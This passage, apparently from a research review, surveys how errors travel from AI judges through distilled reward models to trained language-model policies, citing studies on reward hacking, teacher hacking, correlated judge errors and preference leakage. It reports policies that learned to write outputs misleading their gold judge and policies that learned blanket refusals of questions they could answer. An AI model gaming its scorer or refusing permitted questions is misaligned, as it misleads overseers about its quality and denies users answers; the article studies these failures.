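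Again, the policy trained against the student without reasoning collapsed, while the policy trained against the reasoning student did well with the gold judge by writing outputs that misled it. On Arena-Hard, with a correction for style, this second policy scored 90.8 percent in creative writing and 86.2 percent on the hard prompts, almost equal to o3 on both. Without the correction, it scored 99.2 and 97.2 percent and led every model in the comparison.

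These results are striking, but the evidence is narrow. The two Qwen policies did not reach the Llama policy's level, which Liu and colleagues attribute to differences between the starting models, so the strongest evidence comes from one model. Every student learned from the same gold judge, and no people rated the answers. The lack of human ratings hardly matters for refusals of ordinary requests, which are plainly bad, but it does matter for the earlier part of training, when the gold judge's scores rose slowly for hundreds of steps before the sharp increase. Nobody knows how much of that slow rise was real improvement.

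Scoring the same outputs with several unrelated judges would help with the first problem. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does this in a different experiment, using the unanimous judgments of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 as the reference. Each of the three agrees with human graders about as well as human graders agree with one another. The judges on such a panel could still all make the same mistake, but the panel would reveal a weakness peculiar to one company's models.

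### Later evidence on agreement and outcomes

No direct replication seems to have appeared by early December 2026, but three later studies are relevant to whether agreement predicts how well a scorer works in training.

Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained student judges to copy GPT-4o's verdicts on whether answers to science questions met particular criteria. For each student, they left a Qwen3 model unchanged and trained only a linear classifier, called a probe, on the model's internal state after it had read the question, the answer and one criterion. They then trained the same policy, Qwen3-4B, against each student and had GPT-4o score the results. Agreement in the table is macro-F1, which averages how well a student identifies the criteria an answer meets and those it fails, and has a maximum of 1.

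| Student | Agreement with GPT-4o | Policy's score from GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| None (policy before training) | – | 0.232 |
| 0.6B probe | 0.793 | 0.562 |
| 1.7B probe | 0.835 | 0.643 |
| 4B probe | 0.851 | 0.588 |
| 8B probe | 0.864 | 0.506 |
| 8B, untrained, written verdicts | 0.609 | 0.594 |

Among the copies with 1.7B parameters or more, each one that agreed more closely with the large judge trained a worse policy. An 8B model with no training as a judge had by far the lowest agreement of any scorer, yet it trained the second-best policy. The two columns are less directly comparable than they look, because the agreement figures describe probes tested on a fixed set of answers, and the researchers fitted the 1.7B probe used in training separately, on only 500 labelled responses.

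Xie and colleagues found that the larger probes scored many of the policy's answers close to the maximum, so the reason here may be these near-maximum scores rather than exploitation of flaws. When every answer in a GRPO group scores about 0.99, the remaining differences may be mostly error, and GRPO magnifies them by dividing by their tiny standard deviation. A student can therefore score nearly every answer accurately and still give the policy little to learn from.

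No collapse occurred in this experiment, and all five trained policies scored at least twice as high as the starting model. In a blind comparison, members of the research team preferred the best policy's answers to the starting model's on 72 of 100 questions. GPT-4o chose the trained policy's answers on 80 of the same 100. The gains were therefore at least partly real, unlike those of the Llama policy. The probes learned from yes-or-no verdicts on specific criteria, which may leave less room for manipulation than an overall score, but the two studies differ in too many ways to tell whether this explains the different results.

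Raychev and colleagues used the design most similar to that of Liu and colleagues, but their results seem at first to show the opposite. Their gold judge was a Qwen3-32B model trained to predict which of two Reddit stories had more votes, and their students had between 0.6 and 14 billion parameters. At every size, students that reasoned agreed with the gold judge more often than students that only named a winner did. Yet the students without reasoning trained the better story-writing policy in seven of eight matched comparisons. Their average advantage at the peak was 126 Elo points, equivalent to winning about 67 percent of head-to-head comparisons on the usual scale.

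The way the students were trained largely explains the conflict. The gold judge gave its verdicts without reasoning, so the reasoning students had none to copy and learned by reinforcement learning on the verdicts alone. Liu and colleagues also saw students trained this way fail. When Raychev and colleagues instead trained a 4B student on the reasoning of an ordinary Qwen3-32B, the student agreed with the gold judge only 64.7 percent of the time, compared with 83.2 percent with reinforcement learning. That reasoning was not the gold judge's own, however, and nobody has tested whether a student trained on it would have held up better in use.

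In the same study, the researchers saved a 4B reasoning student at several points in a single training run and trained a policy against each version. Training against the version with 79.2 percent agreement produced a better policy than training against the later version with 82.3 percent. This weakens the idea that agreement reliably predicts policy quality as long as the training method stays the same, although it is one comparison on one task.

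The reliability of these rankings depends on the gold judge. Raychev and colleagues had a much larger Qwen3 model compare 80 pairs of stories from the policies' best points, and it preferred the policy trained without reasoning in 42 of them, which is indistinguishable from chance. In one setting, 94 percent of the higher-rated policy's stories began with the same line. The policy had settled on a formula that the gold judge rated highly, which may explain part of its 126-point advantage.

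A judge's agreement with the truth on the policy's own early outputs has been a somewhat better predictor. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, the maths experiment with no student, measured each judge's AUC on the policies' own solutions before training. After training, it measured how much more often the judge accepted wrong solutions, on a scale from 0 (no more often than at the start) to 1 (always). Across 12 combinations of judge and policy, the rank correlation was −0.69, so better judges tended to accept fewer wrong solutions. With 12 cases, the uncertainty is wide (−0.94 to −0.14).

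Within the Qwen2.5 family, judges with higher AUCs ended lower on the acceptance scale. For the smaller policy, the judges with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters had AUCs of 0.74, 0.84 and 0.89, and ended at 0.98, 0.82 and 0.37. The relationship was much weaker between families. A Llama judge with 8 billion parameters and an OLMo judge with 7 billion began with nearly equal AUCs, 0.84 and 0.83, but ended at 0.67 and 0.85.

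## Experiments that follow errors through successive models

The Llama policy in Liu and colleagues' experiment learned to mislead a judge that had never scored it, perhaps because the student reward model had picked up the judge's weakness. Other weaknesses were confined to the student. Several experiments have tracked which errors pass from one model to the next. Each isolates part of the chain from judge to student reward model to policy, but none covers all of it.

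### A copy of a copy

Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues (2025), in *On Teacher Hacking in Language Model Distillation*, built a chain of three models and measured how far the last one drifted from the first. Their models write text and do not score it, so the results apply to reward models only by analogy. (In this experiment, "student" means a small text generator.)

The first model, the oracle, was Flan-T5-XL, which has three billion parameters. The researchers treated its answers as the truth. They trained a teacher and a smaller student on some of those answers, then trained the student to match the teacher's next-token probabilities on a larger set of 200,000 to 500,000 prompts. Teachers had 250 or 800 million parameters, and students had 77 or 250 million. The three tasks were summarizing news articles (XSum), translating English into German (WMT-14) and following general instructions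 (Natural Instructions).

Throughout training, the researchers measured the student's KL divergence from both the teacher and the oracle on held-out prompts. They call it "teacher hacking" when the student keeps getting closer to the teacher while moving away from the oracle. In ordinary overfitting, by contrast, the student also stops getting closer to the teacher on held-out prompts.

In the main experiment, an 800-million-parameter teacher wrote one summary for each of 200,000 articles, and a 250-million-parameter student trained on this fixed set for 50 passes. The student's divergence from the teacher kept falling, but its divergence from the oracle fell to about 18.8 and then rose by less than about one point. The same thing happened on the other two tasks. When the 800-million-parameter teacher taught the 77-million-parameter student, both divergences rose, which is ordinary overfitting.

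The effect disappeared when the teacher or the student wrote new summaries for every batch. The student's divergences then fell throughout training, to about 7 from the teacher and 17 from the oracle, while the student trained on fixed data never got below about 9 and 19. The student that matched the teacher more closely was therefore also closer to the oracle. This comparison suggests that the harm came from repeating the same data, not from matching the teacher closely, although Tiapkin and colleagues describe teacher hacking as exploiting the teacher's imperfections.

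Limiting training to between one and three passes also avoided the problem. Reducing prompt variety, by using a fifth as many articles with five summaries of each, hardly changed the training loss or the divergence from the teacher, but the student ended further from the oracle. In translation, prompt variety made almost no difference, possibly because the sentences were already short and similar. Developers have no oracle, but the divergence from the teacher gave a warning sign. With fresh samples it fell along a straight line on logarithmic axes, while with fixed data it left that line at about the time the problem began.

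If these results carry over to reward models, teacher hacking poses little risk to a student trained for one or two passes. Fresh samples do not correct the teacher's own errors, however. Zhan, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *Distillation Traps and Guards*, had a small model write several answers to each question and checked whether a larger teacher's probabilities favoured the correct ones. On SuperGPQA, a set of hard academic questions, the distillation loss was lower for a wrong answer than for a correct one on 60 percent of prompts with an eight-billion-parameter Qwen3 teacher, and on 66 percent with a 32-billion-parameter one. On maths the figures were between 35 and 39 percent. Even when a student trains on its own answers, much of the teacher's feedback can therefore favour wrong ones.

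### What a policy learns from a judge's verdicts

Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, studied how a judge's errors reach a policy. In 814 runs, they trained either Qwen2.5-7B or Llama-3.1-8B to answer short factual questions or say "I don't know". The reward was 1 for an answer the grader accepted, 0 for one it rejected, and 0.5 for "I don't know". Each run trained the policy using GRPO with a KL penalty for 120 steps on 750 questions, then tested it on about 750 new ones. Most graders were open models with 8 to 13 billion parameters that saw the question and the policy's answer but not the correct answer. The graders scored the policy directly, without a student reward model.

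Errors about individual answers mostly did not carry over to new questions. On training questions, a judge accepted its own policy's wrong answers 34 percentage points more often than other judges did. On new questions, the gap was 3 points. The researchers also built a grader that accepted an arbitrary 35 percent of wrong answers, chosen with no pattern a model could learn. After training, it accepted 83 to 85 percent of its policy's wrong answers on the training questions and 35 to 36 percent on new ones, about the rate expected by chance.

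Correct knowledge hardly spread either. Policies trained with the answer key or with a much stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 5.5, chose which new questions to answer about as well as the untrained model could by sampling 32 answers and abstaining when those answers disagreed. The grader's knowledge added roughly one correct answer per hundred questions.

The judge's errors did spread when they affected a whole category of questions. At its ordinary threshold, a judge accepts so many wrong answers that the policy learns to answer everything, so training the policy to abstain requires a stricter threshold. At the strictest setting, the Qwen3.5-9B judge accepted only answers to which it assigned a probability of being correct above 0.98. It rejected "Rome" as the capital of the Roman Republic because it assigned that answer 0.96. Of the 750 training questions, 17 were about capitals of former states.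 Llama answered 12 of these correctly, but the judge rejected 11 of the 12 correct answers. After training, Llama refused to name 98 percent of the 187 other former-state capitals it had previously named correctly, but only 1 percent of present-day capitals.

To test whether those few verdicts were the cause, Yue and Vance replaced the judge with a fixed list of verdicts and changed only the 12 by hand. With the more lenient list, the grader accepted about as many answers as the answer key did. Llama then refused 5 percent of the unseen former-state capitals when all 12 answers were accepted and 90 percent when all 12 were rejected. Across three runs of each kind, the rates ranged from 0 to 13 percent and from 79 to 100 percent. With a stricter list, rejecting none, four, eight or all 12 led to refusal rates of 31, 85, 91 and 97 percent. Strictness therefore increased refusals even when the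 grader accepted every answer in the category.

When the researchers blocked the words "I don't know", Llama policies trained with the strict judges correctly named 95 percent of the capitals they had previously refused to name, so training had not erased most of this knowledge.

### Policies that went further than their judges

The Llama policies' refusals were more extreme than their judges' verdicts. The table covers capitals that Llama knew before training, with each judge at its strictest setting.

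| Judge | Former states: judge rejects (%) | Former states: policy refuses (%) | Present-day states: judge rejects (%) | Present-day states: policy refuses (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5, 9B | 87 | 98 | 14 | 1 |
| Mistral-Nemo, 12B | 86 | 94 | 9 | 6 |
| Gemma-4, 12B | 63 | 91 | 12 | 1 |
| OLMo-2, 13B | 84 | 89 | 46 | 5 |

The reward partly explains this. On a new question the policy cannot consult the judge, and it may have little information beyond the question's category. If the judge accepts 37 percent of correct answers in a category, answering earns 0.37 on average and refusing earns 0.5, so the best response is to refuse every time. If the judge accepts 54 percent, the best response is to answer every time, so a difference of 17 percentage points between judges reverses the policy's best response. This argument gets only the general direction right, because Yue and Vance tested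 a rule based on expected reward and found that it did not explain the differences between judges.

Qwen exaggerated less. In seven of eight comparisons at the two stricter settings, it refused a smaller share of former-state capitals than its judge rejected. But at the strictest setting, it still refused 31 to 58 percent of those its judge would have accepted.

A faithful copy of a judge would pass on the same doubt. When the researchers trained the Qwen policy on a fixed list of the Qwen judge's verdicts on the untrained policy's answers, it refused to name 82 percent of the former-state capitals it had previously gotten right, the same share as with the live judge. A student reward model would also have to score new answers, and nobody has tested whether it would increase or reduce the doubt.

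The experiment was also limited to answers only a few words long, and the researchers built the capitals test after noticing the judges' doubt in the training data. But they found a second lost category on 2,569 fresh questions. Llama policies trained with the strict judges refused 83 percent of the "In what country is X?" questions that the untrained model reliably got right, compared with 42 percent under equally strict random rejection. In a preliminary test with open-ended requests, the judges' rejections of harmless answers did not cluster by category, so the researchers did not train policies on such requests.

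### Why averages and majority votes missed the problem

A developer would normally monitor accuracy and the share of questions on which the policy abstains, but the loss of the category was not visible in either figure. Only 11 of the 750 ordinary test questions asked for former-state capitals that Llama knew, so losing all of them would lower accuracy by about 1.5 points. Under the lenient grader, Llama abstained on 6 to 8 percent of test questions whether the 12 verdicts were all acceptances or all rejections.

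Strict judges caused about as many refusals overall as equally strict random rejection. Across three datasets, policies trained with the judges refused to give 25.5 known answers per 100 new questions, compared with 26.6 for policies trained with random rejection. The judges only changed which questions the policies refused, so a developer has to count refusals by category to see the damage.

A majority vote of five judges did not help. The panel distinguished right answers from wrong ones better than its members did, with AUCs of 0.96 and 0.90 on the two policies' answers, compared with 0.90 to 0.94 and 0.82 to 0.87 for single judges. But at the strictest setting it still rejected 10 or 11 of the 12 former-state answers, and the policies trained with it declined to name 85 percent (Qwen) and 95 percent (Llama) of the capitals they had previously named correctly.

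The panel failed because its members often rejected the same correct answers. When one of the four judges rejected a correct answer, at least two of the other three also rejected it 76 to 88 percent of the time. Some of this overlap is due to strictness alone, since each judge rejected roughly half of all correct answers. Had the judges made their errors independently, at least two of the other three would still have joined a rejection about 45 percent of the time on Qwen's answers and 63 percent on Llama's. A less strict panel would have rejected only two and four of the 12, but the researchers did not train a policy with it.

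*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) expresses the problem as a number of independent votes. If k judges' errors have an average correlation of ρ, the panel is worth about

k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent judges. For nine judges with ρ = 0.39, this comes to 2.18. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise it above 1/ρ, or about 2.6. On 51 of 1,000 items all nine judges were wrong, whereas independent errors would have produced less than one such item.

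A majority vote can even be less accurate than the best model in the group. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3 percent of questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5 percent correctly. At least one model was right on 98.4 percent of questions. The models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average, so counting votes could not recover the right answer.

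### Mistakes that models have in common

To allow for the agreement that accuracy alone produces, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, define a measure of similarity for multiple-choice questions:

κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

Here c_obs is the probability that two models choose the same option, and c_exp is the probability that two independent models of the same accuracy would do so if their wrong answers were spread evenly over the wrong options. Suppose two models each get 80 percent of four-option questions right. Then c_exp is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 / 3, or 0.653. If they agree on 75 percent of questions, κ is 0.28, compared with 0 for independent models.

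Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared each with models from other developers in the same band. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found the same pattern, and also found that shared characteristics made models' errors more alike. But two models with no publicly known connection gave the same answer on 99.9 percent of the questions that both got wrong.

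Similarity affects what a model can gain from another model's labels. In a second experiment, Goel and colleagues trained models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on labels from models of 1 to 3 billion that had already been fine-tuned for the task. The larger models started at 75.1 percent accuracy on average, 4.1 points below their labellers. Training raised their accuracy by 7.4 points, so they overtook their labellers. Gains were largest on tasks where the two models had made different mistakes. The correlation between similarity and gain was −0.85, or −0.35 after allowing for the gap in accuracy.

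These results support the idea that a trained copy can correct its source, but the copies were larger than their sources. In a reward-model chain, the student is smaller than the judge and has less knowledge of its own with which to correct it. If the student also shares the judge's misconceptions, nothing in its training would lead it to abandon them.

### Judges that favour their own descendants

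Judges can also favour models that resemble them. Goel and colleagues had nine judges mark answers to 8,707 questions without showing them the correct answers. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71 percent of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B as correct and 67 percent of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although Llama was more accurate on a multiple-choice version of the questions (51 percent against 41). After the researchers controlled for accuracy, every judge still tended to give higher marks to models more similar to itself, with correlations between 0.35 and 0.65.

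Training one model on another's outputs can create this kind of resemblance. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer 30,000 prompts, and trained copies of two smaller models on each set of answers. The three large models then judged the trained copies against one another.

The researchers measured favouritism by comparing a model's win rate under the judge that generated its training data with the average of its win rates under that judge and a rival. For example, a model that wins 60 percent of comparisons under the judge that generated its data and 40 percent under the rival averages 50 percent, so its win rate under the first judge is 20 percent above its average. The preference leakage score is the mean of this excess for the two models in a pair.

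For Mistral-7B models descended from GPT-4o and Gemini, the score was 23.6 percent. The researchers then used a trained Mistral model to write data for a fresh Mistral model. This second generation scored 19.3 percent when both stages used the same prompts and 22.3 percent when they used different ones, so the extra generation barely weakened the effect. The score was lower, at 8.9 percent, when the judge came from the same series as the source model, and 2.8 percent when it came from an older series by the same developer.

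A policy in a reward-model chain learns from verdicts and usually not from the judge's writing. In the closest comparison, the small models trained directly on the large models' preferences between pairs of answers, and the score was only 5.2 percent. The effect also depended on which models were paired. Pairing GPT-4o with Llama produced almost no leakage (−0.1 and 1.7 percent for the two smaller models), and all the large scores came from pairs that included Gemini.

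Much of the preference seems to come from style. In a repeat of the experiment with a newer Gemini judge, a separate model rewrote the answers to remove their distinctive style while keeping their meaning, and the score for the GPT and Gemini pair fell from 17.5 to 9.0 percent. When asked to identify answers from models derived from them, the judges mostly did about as well as guessing or worse. A small classifier trained to identify which of the three sources an answer came from was right 82 percent of the time. Telling a judge not to favor related models is therefore unlikely to work, because it usually cannot identify their answers.

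The score shows that a policy may look better or worse depending on whether its judge was involved in its training. It cannot show which judge is closer to the truth, because it compares judges with one another and not with people.

### What a reward model keeps from its base model

A student reward model can also get errors from the pretrained language model it usually starts as, because preference training may leave some of that model's leanings in place. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) looked for such leanings in ten leading reward models built on Google's Gemma or Meta's Llama. They used each reward model to score every token in its vocabulary as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?"

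Reward models built on Llama gave relatively higher scores to words about achievement and independence, while those built on Gemma gave relatively higher scores to words about relationships. In one pair, which the same developer trained on the same preference data, the Llama version scored forms of "Freedom" highest and the Gemma version scored forms of "Love" highest. The underlying language models showed the same difference in the probabilities they gave these words before any reward training.

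The researchers then trained their own reward models from a Llama and a Gemma model, with identical data and settings. When they trained on about 77,000 comparisons, the gap narrowed at first but stopped narrowing about a third of the way through. In other runs, largely removing the gap took roughly 100,000 comparisons or more. A Qwen-based reward model still differed from both after 100,000. Two reward models from another group showed a large gap after more than 630,000 comparisons, though their training method deliberately preserved the base model's ability to write text and may have preserved its leanings too.

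By contrast, *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models* (2025) suggests that most of the bias in its reward models came from the training data rather than from the base models. The paper studied how small changes to the start of a prompt shift a reward model's preferences. Each base model had its own pattern of bias, but the patterns became similar after reward training.

The two findings are compatible if labels override a base model's leanings only for the kinds of comparison the labels cover. Preference data rarely includes a comparison of "Freedom" and "Love" as one-word answers, and Monteiro Paes and colleagues' example of refusals showed that a student's loss can be unaffected by comparisons that never occur in training. This explanation is untested. If it is right, the base model's influence would be greatest on unusual outputs, which policy training is also likely to reach.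 Retraining the student from the same base would not expose the error, because every such student would share it.

### Which errors cancel, persist or grow

Errors in a chain of models can be random, systematic or shared. Systematic errors follow a pattern that the next model could learn, such as occurring with one kind of question or style of answer, while random errors do not. Shared errors occur in several models, so they are usually systematic as well.

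Yue and Vance compared different errors by dividing each error's effect on new questions by its effect on training questions. A value of 0 means the error affected only the training questions, and 1 means it affected new questions just as much.

| Error in the grader | Share carried over to new questions |
|---|---|
| Accepts wrong answers chosen arbitrarily | 0.01 |
| Rejects right answers on a random half of each kind of question | 0.04 |
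| Accepts wrong answers that other judges reject | 0.09 |
| Rejects right answers as a strict judge does | 0.17–0.27 |
| Accepts wrong answers that all the judges accept | 0.26 |
| Accepts long wrong answers | 0.67 |
| Rejects right answers to certain kinds of question | 0.77–0.87 |

Random errors mostly cancel on new inputs, with two exceptions. First, the policy still memorizes wrong answers that it was rewarded for in training. Second, errors that fall on random questions can still be biased in one direction. On the NQ-open dataset, the answer key wrongly rejected 37 to 39 percent of correct answers, spread across all kinds of question. This made the policies refuse much more often in general, and four of six Qwen runs ended up refusing every question.

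Systematic errors persist because the next model can detect the same pattern in new inputs. They grow when the reward turns uncertainty into an all-or-nothing choice, as it did for the former-state capitals. But errors do not always grow. The OLMo judge's uncertainty about present-day capitals mostly disappeared in its Llama policy.

Taking a vote does not remove errors that the voters share. A judge that makes the same errors will also miss them, as happened when gpt-oss-120b gave high scores to the Llama policy's refusals.

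## Distilled reward models compared with direct use of the judge

A developer with enough compute can skip the student and have the judge score every output during training. This eliminates copying error, but judge error remains, and training now directly reinforces outputs that the judge overrates. Which method trains the better policy depends on which error does more harm, and only a few experiments have compared the methods.

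### The 2023 comparison

The main evidence comes from Lee and colleagues (released 2023, published 2024). When they used the judge directly, it rated one summary at a time from 1 to 10. The reward was the judge's expected rating, rescaled to between −1 and 1.

To save compute, the researchers used a version of PaLM 2 Extra-Small tuned to follow instructions as the judge instead of PaLM 2 Large, so the judge was no larger than the policy. They also trained a student of the same size on this judge's comparisons to see what difference distillation made. Human evaluators then ranked the summaries.

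| Policy's reward came from | Compared with | Evaluators preferred it (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Small judge, directly | Starting policy | 74 |
| Student of the small judge | Starting policy | 68 |
| Student of the large judge | Starting policy | 71 |
| Small judge, directly | Policy trained on the small judge's student | 60 |

The gap between 74 and 68 percent and the 60 percent result in the head-to-head comparison were both statistically significant. The researchers also tried direct scoring on helpful dialogue, where evaluators preferred the trained policy to the starting one 66 percent of the time. The judge and the starting policy were the same model, so the model improved by learning from its own ratings. A policy trained on the large judge's student reached 63 percent, but the researchers had no student of the small judge, so only the summarization result compares the two methods using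 the same judge.

Lee and colleagues suggest that asking the judge directly works better because it avoids both the losses from distillation and the problem of a stale student. Their experiment can't separate these two explanations. Doing so would take a third policy, trained with a student that the researchers kept updating on new outputs. The methods also differed in what they asked of the judge, which rated single summaries when used directly but compared summaries to train the student. Part of the gain may come from this difference.

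The student was as large as its judge, so the experiment does not show what happens when a developer compresses a large judge into a small model. Compression would probably add copying error and make direct use look even better. The small judge agreed with human preferences on only 62.7 percent of test pairs, compared with 78.0 percent for the large one, yet the policy trained directly on the small judge did at least as well against the starting policy as the one trained on the large judge's student. Nobody compared those two policies head to head, but adding a student seems to have hurt at least as much as using a judge that was 15 points less accurate.

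The models date from 2023, and both the judge and the policy were weak by today's standards. *Direct Advantage Regression* (2025) builds on the same idea and trains policies on scores that an AI judge gives to fresh outputs. But no later study seems to have repeated the controlled comparison with current models, training one policy with a judge directly and another with a reward model distilled from that judge.

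### A comparison in which neither method worked

The closest later attempt is small and hard to interpret. *Training Ethical Language Models via Reinforcement Learning from AI Feedback* (Duarte-Vasquez, Thapa and colleagues, FLAIRS 2026) trained a policy, the three-billion-parameter Flan-T5-XL, to make moral judgments under five ethical frameworks. For the distilled version, Gemini 1.5 Pro chose one written justification from each pair, and a separate 410-million-parameter student for each framework learned its choices. For the direct version, GPT-OSS scored the policy's justifications during training. The table gives the share of the policy's moral choices that matched human labels.

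| Framework | Original model (%) | After supervised fine-tuning (%) | After training on the student (%) | After training on the judge (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commonsense | 52.0 | 62.7 | 52.3 | 51.3 |
| Virtue ethics | 55.5 | 78.6 | 56.4 | 56.6 |
| Utilitarianism | 33.3 | 96.9 | 32.2 | 33.6 |
| Deontology | 51.2 | 48.5 | 51.9 | 51.4 |
| Justice | 57.9 | 61.5 | 59.5 | 57.0 |

Supervised fine-tuning on labelled examples helped in four of the five frameworks, though the researchers think a pattern in the order of the answers inflated the utilitarian figure. Both kinds of reinforcement learning left accuracy close to the original model's. The student did slightly better than the judge on three frameworks and slightly worse on two. The two versions used different judges, so even a clear difference between them would have been hard to explain.

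The students' test accuracy is a poor guide to their fidelity. Duarte-Vasquez and colleagues report that the students ranked between 64 and 94 percent of test pairs correctly, but the test counted every answer from Gemini as better than the matching answer from Llama 2, so a student could score well by recognizing Gemini's style. The researchers also inverted the results for virtue ethics and justice, because the answers marked as worse turned out to be more detailed. By the original labels, those two students ranked only 29 and 6 percent of pairs correctly.

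The researchers attribute the failure to reward hacking and to a policy too weak to learn from the rewards. Their results are evidence against reward hacking, at least for the distilled version. The students rated answers from the policy trained on their own scores above answers from the fine-tuned policy only 15 to 49 percent of the time. Reinforcement learning had apparently lowered the reward it was supposed to raise, which suggests that the training itself went wrong. The study therefore provides little evidence about the harm that distillation does.

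### Students compared with other scorers

A developer who can't afford to run a large judge throughout training may choose between a student distilled from that judge and an off-the-shelf small model. Raychev and colleagues compared these options in their story-writing experiment, using scorers and policies of four billion parameters. Among scorers that gave only a verdict, the policy trained with the student peaked at 961 Elo points under the gold judge, compared with 476 for the policy trained with the off-the-shelf model. On the usual Elo scale, the first policy would win about 94 percent of head-to-head comparisons with the second.

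Among scorers that reasoned before scoring, the student's policy peaked at 803 points but had dropped to 501 by step 460, when the untrained scorer's policy scored 542. The benefit of distillation therefore depended on when training stopped. The comparison also favours the students, because they had learned the preferences of the gold judge that scored the policies.

Moving from a student to direct use often changes the kind of scorer as well, since a judge writes text and most students output a single number. Three studies compare these two kinds of reward model, and they disagree:

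- *RRC* (2026) trained both kinds from one three-billion-parameter Llama model on the same preference data. The text-writing model ranked answers much better, but brought only marginal improvement when its verdict probabilities served as the reward.
- *Echo-N1* (2025) used the same preference data for both kinds in empathetic dialogue. Training against the numerical model, which had 72 billion parameters, led to severe reward hacking, while training against the text-writing model stayed stable.
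- *SHE* (2025), on search results in online shopping, reports gains of 0.62 points with a text-writing reward model and 0.27 with a numerical one.

Direct use of the judge could thus do better partly because of the judge's format, and not only because it skips distillation. A comparison with a badly trained student would also exaggerate the harm from distillation. *RM-Distiller* (2026) reports that students from its improved distillation method trained better policies than ordinary Bradley-Terry students did, under three reinforcement learning algorithms.

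### Judge error without a student

Removing the student does not correct the judge's own errors. In a school maths experiment, *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (October 2026) shows how far those errors can grow when there is no student. The policies were Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, fine-tuned on 2,000 worked solutions and then trained on 5,473 other problems. The judge answered yes or no to whether each solution's final answer was correct, and the reward depended on how strongly it leaned towards yes.

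At the start, the smaller policy solved 33 percent of 200 held-out problems. The table shows its results after 150 steps with seven judges. If an accepted answer counts as 1 and a rejected one as 0, average judge error is the share of answers the judge accepts minus the share that are correct.

| Judge | Accepted before (%) | Accepted after (%) | Correct after (%) | Judge error before (points) | Judge error after (points) |
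|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5B | 68 | 100 | 9 | 35 | 91 |
| Qwen2.5, 3B | 57 | 91 | 25 | 24 | 66 |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 47 | 58 | 33 | 14 | 25 |
| Llama 3.2, 3B | 60 | 91 | 11 | 27 | 80 |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 60 | 88 | 30 | 27 | 58 |
| OLMo 2, 1B | 62 | 100 | 2 | 29 | 98 |
| OLMo 2, 7B | 59 | 94 | 21 | 26 | 73 |

Every judge's error grew during training. With the 3B Qwen judge, the acceptance rate rose from 57 to 91 percent, and the policy's accuracy never exceeded its starting value. The larger judge in each family accepted a smaller share of wrong answers, but even the 7B Qwen judge accepted about half of those the policies wrote late in training.

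Most of these answers were fluent solutions with an ordinary mistake. In one problem, Randy drew 5 pictures, Peter drew 3 more than Randy, and Quincy drew 20 more than Peter. The larger policy worked out 5, 8 and 28 correctly, but gave their sum as 31 instead of 41. The 7B judge gave this solution 0.82 out of 1.

Nobody had trained these judges on the policy's early outputs, so they could not become stale. Their error still grew, because they had accepted some kinds of wrong answer from the beginning and training the policy made those kinds more common. A judge's accuracy on early outputs can therefore overstate its later accuracy, as a student's can. Liu and colleagues' judge was much larger and did reason, but it failed in a similar way on refusals.

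The experimenters repeated the training with the true answers as the reward, to check whether the judges had caused the lack of progress. The larger policy improved by 5.4 percentage points on 500 held-out problems (95 percent interval 1.3 to 9.6). It had shown no detectable improvement with judges, so the judges do seem responsible in its case. The smaller policy gained only 2.2 points (interval −1.5 to 5.9), so its failure to improve under the 3B judge may have had nothing to do with the judge. Its decline under the 1.5B judge, however, does seem to be due to the judge. On the same 200 problems as in the table, the smaller policy ended at 32 percent with true answers, 25 percent under the 3B Qwen judge and 9 percent under the 1.5B one.

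During training, the policy samples each token according to its probabilities. The accuracy of these sampled answers rose in 11 of 12 combinations of judge and policy, which a developer watching them could have mistaken for progress. With the smaller policy and the 3B judge, sampled accuracy on held-out problems had risen by 13 points at step 50, but accuracy when the policy always chose the most likely token had changed by only 0.4 points. Training had mostly made the policy give its usual answers more consistently. The same thing happened at step 50 with true answers as the reward, so it is not a sign of reward hacking.

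A judge's own ability may matter more than its lead over the policy, but this is less certain. The 3B judge was 6.3 times the size of the smaller policy, and the 7B judge was 4.9 times the size of the larger one. Despite the 3B judge's greater relative size, its rate of accepting wrong answers rose 30 percent of the way from its initial level to 100 percent in about 17 steps, compared with 45 for the 7B judge. According to the same paper, Kenton and colleagues' 2026 study of debate training also found that weakening a fixed judge sped up reward hacking. But the experimenters could not formally separate the two explanations because they had only 12 combinations, which shared judges and policies.

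The setting was also easy to exploit, because there was no KL penalty and the judges answered in one word without reasoning. A judge that worked through Randy's problem might have caught the wrong sum. Each combination had only two to four runs. The direction of the results is more likely than their magnitude to hold for today's larger models.

Some of the errors were specific to particular judges. A 3B Llama model re-scored wrong answers that had fooled the Qwen judges. Those that had fooled the 1.5B Qwen judge fooled Llama barely more than wrong answers from before training did, while those that had fooled the larger Qwen judges fooled it somewhat more. A second judge from another family would therefore have caught many of the 1.5B judge's mistakes, but fewer of the larger judges' mistakes.

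### What developers disclose about their choice

Developers most often say they use a student because it is cheaper. In *RoboAlign-R1*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a model that predicts video of a robot's actions. Their judge had eight billion parameters and rated videos on six qualities, such as whether the robot followed its instructions. They considered it too slow to use during reinforcement learning, so they distilled it into a student with 98 million parameters that scores about 50 videos a second. They reported that this cut scoring costs more than tenfold.

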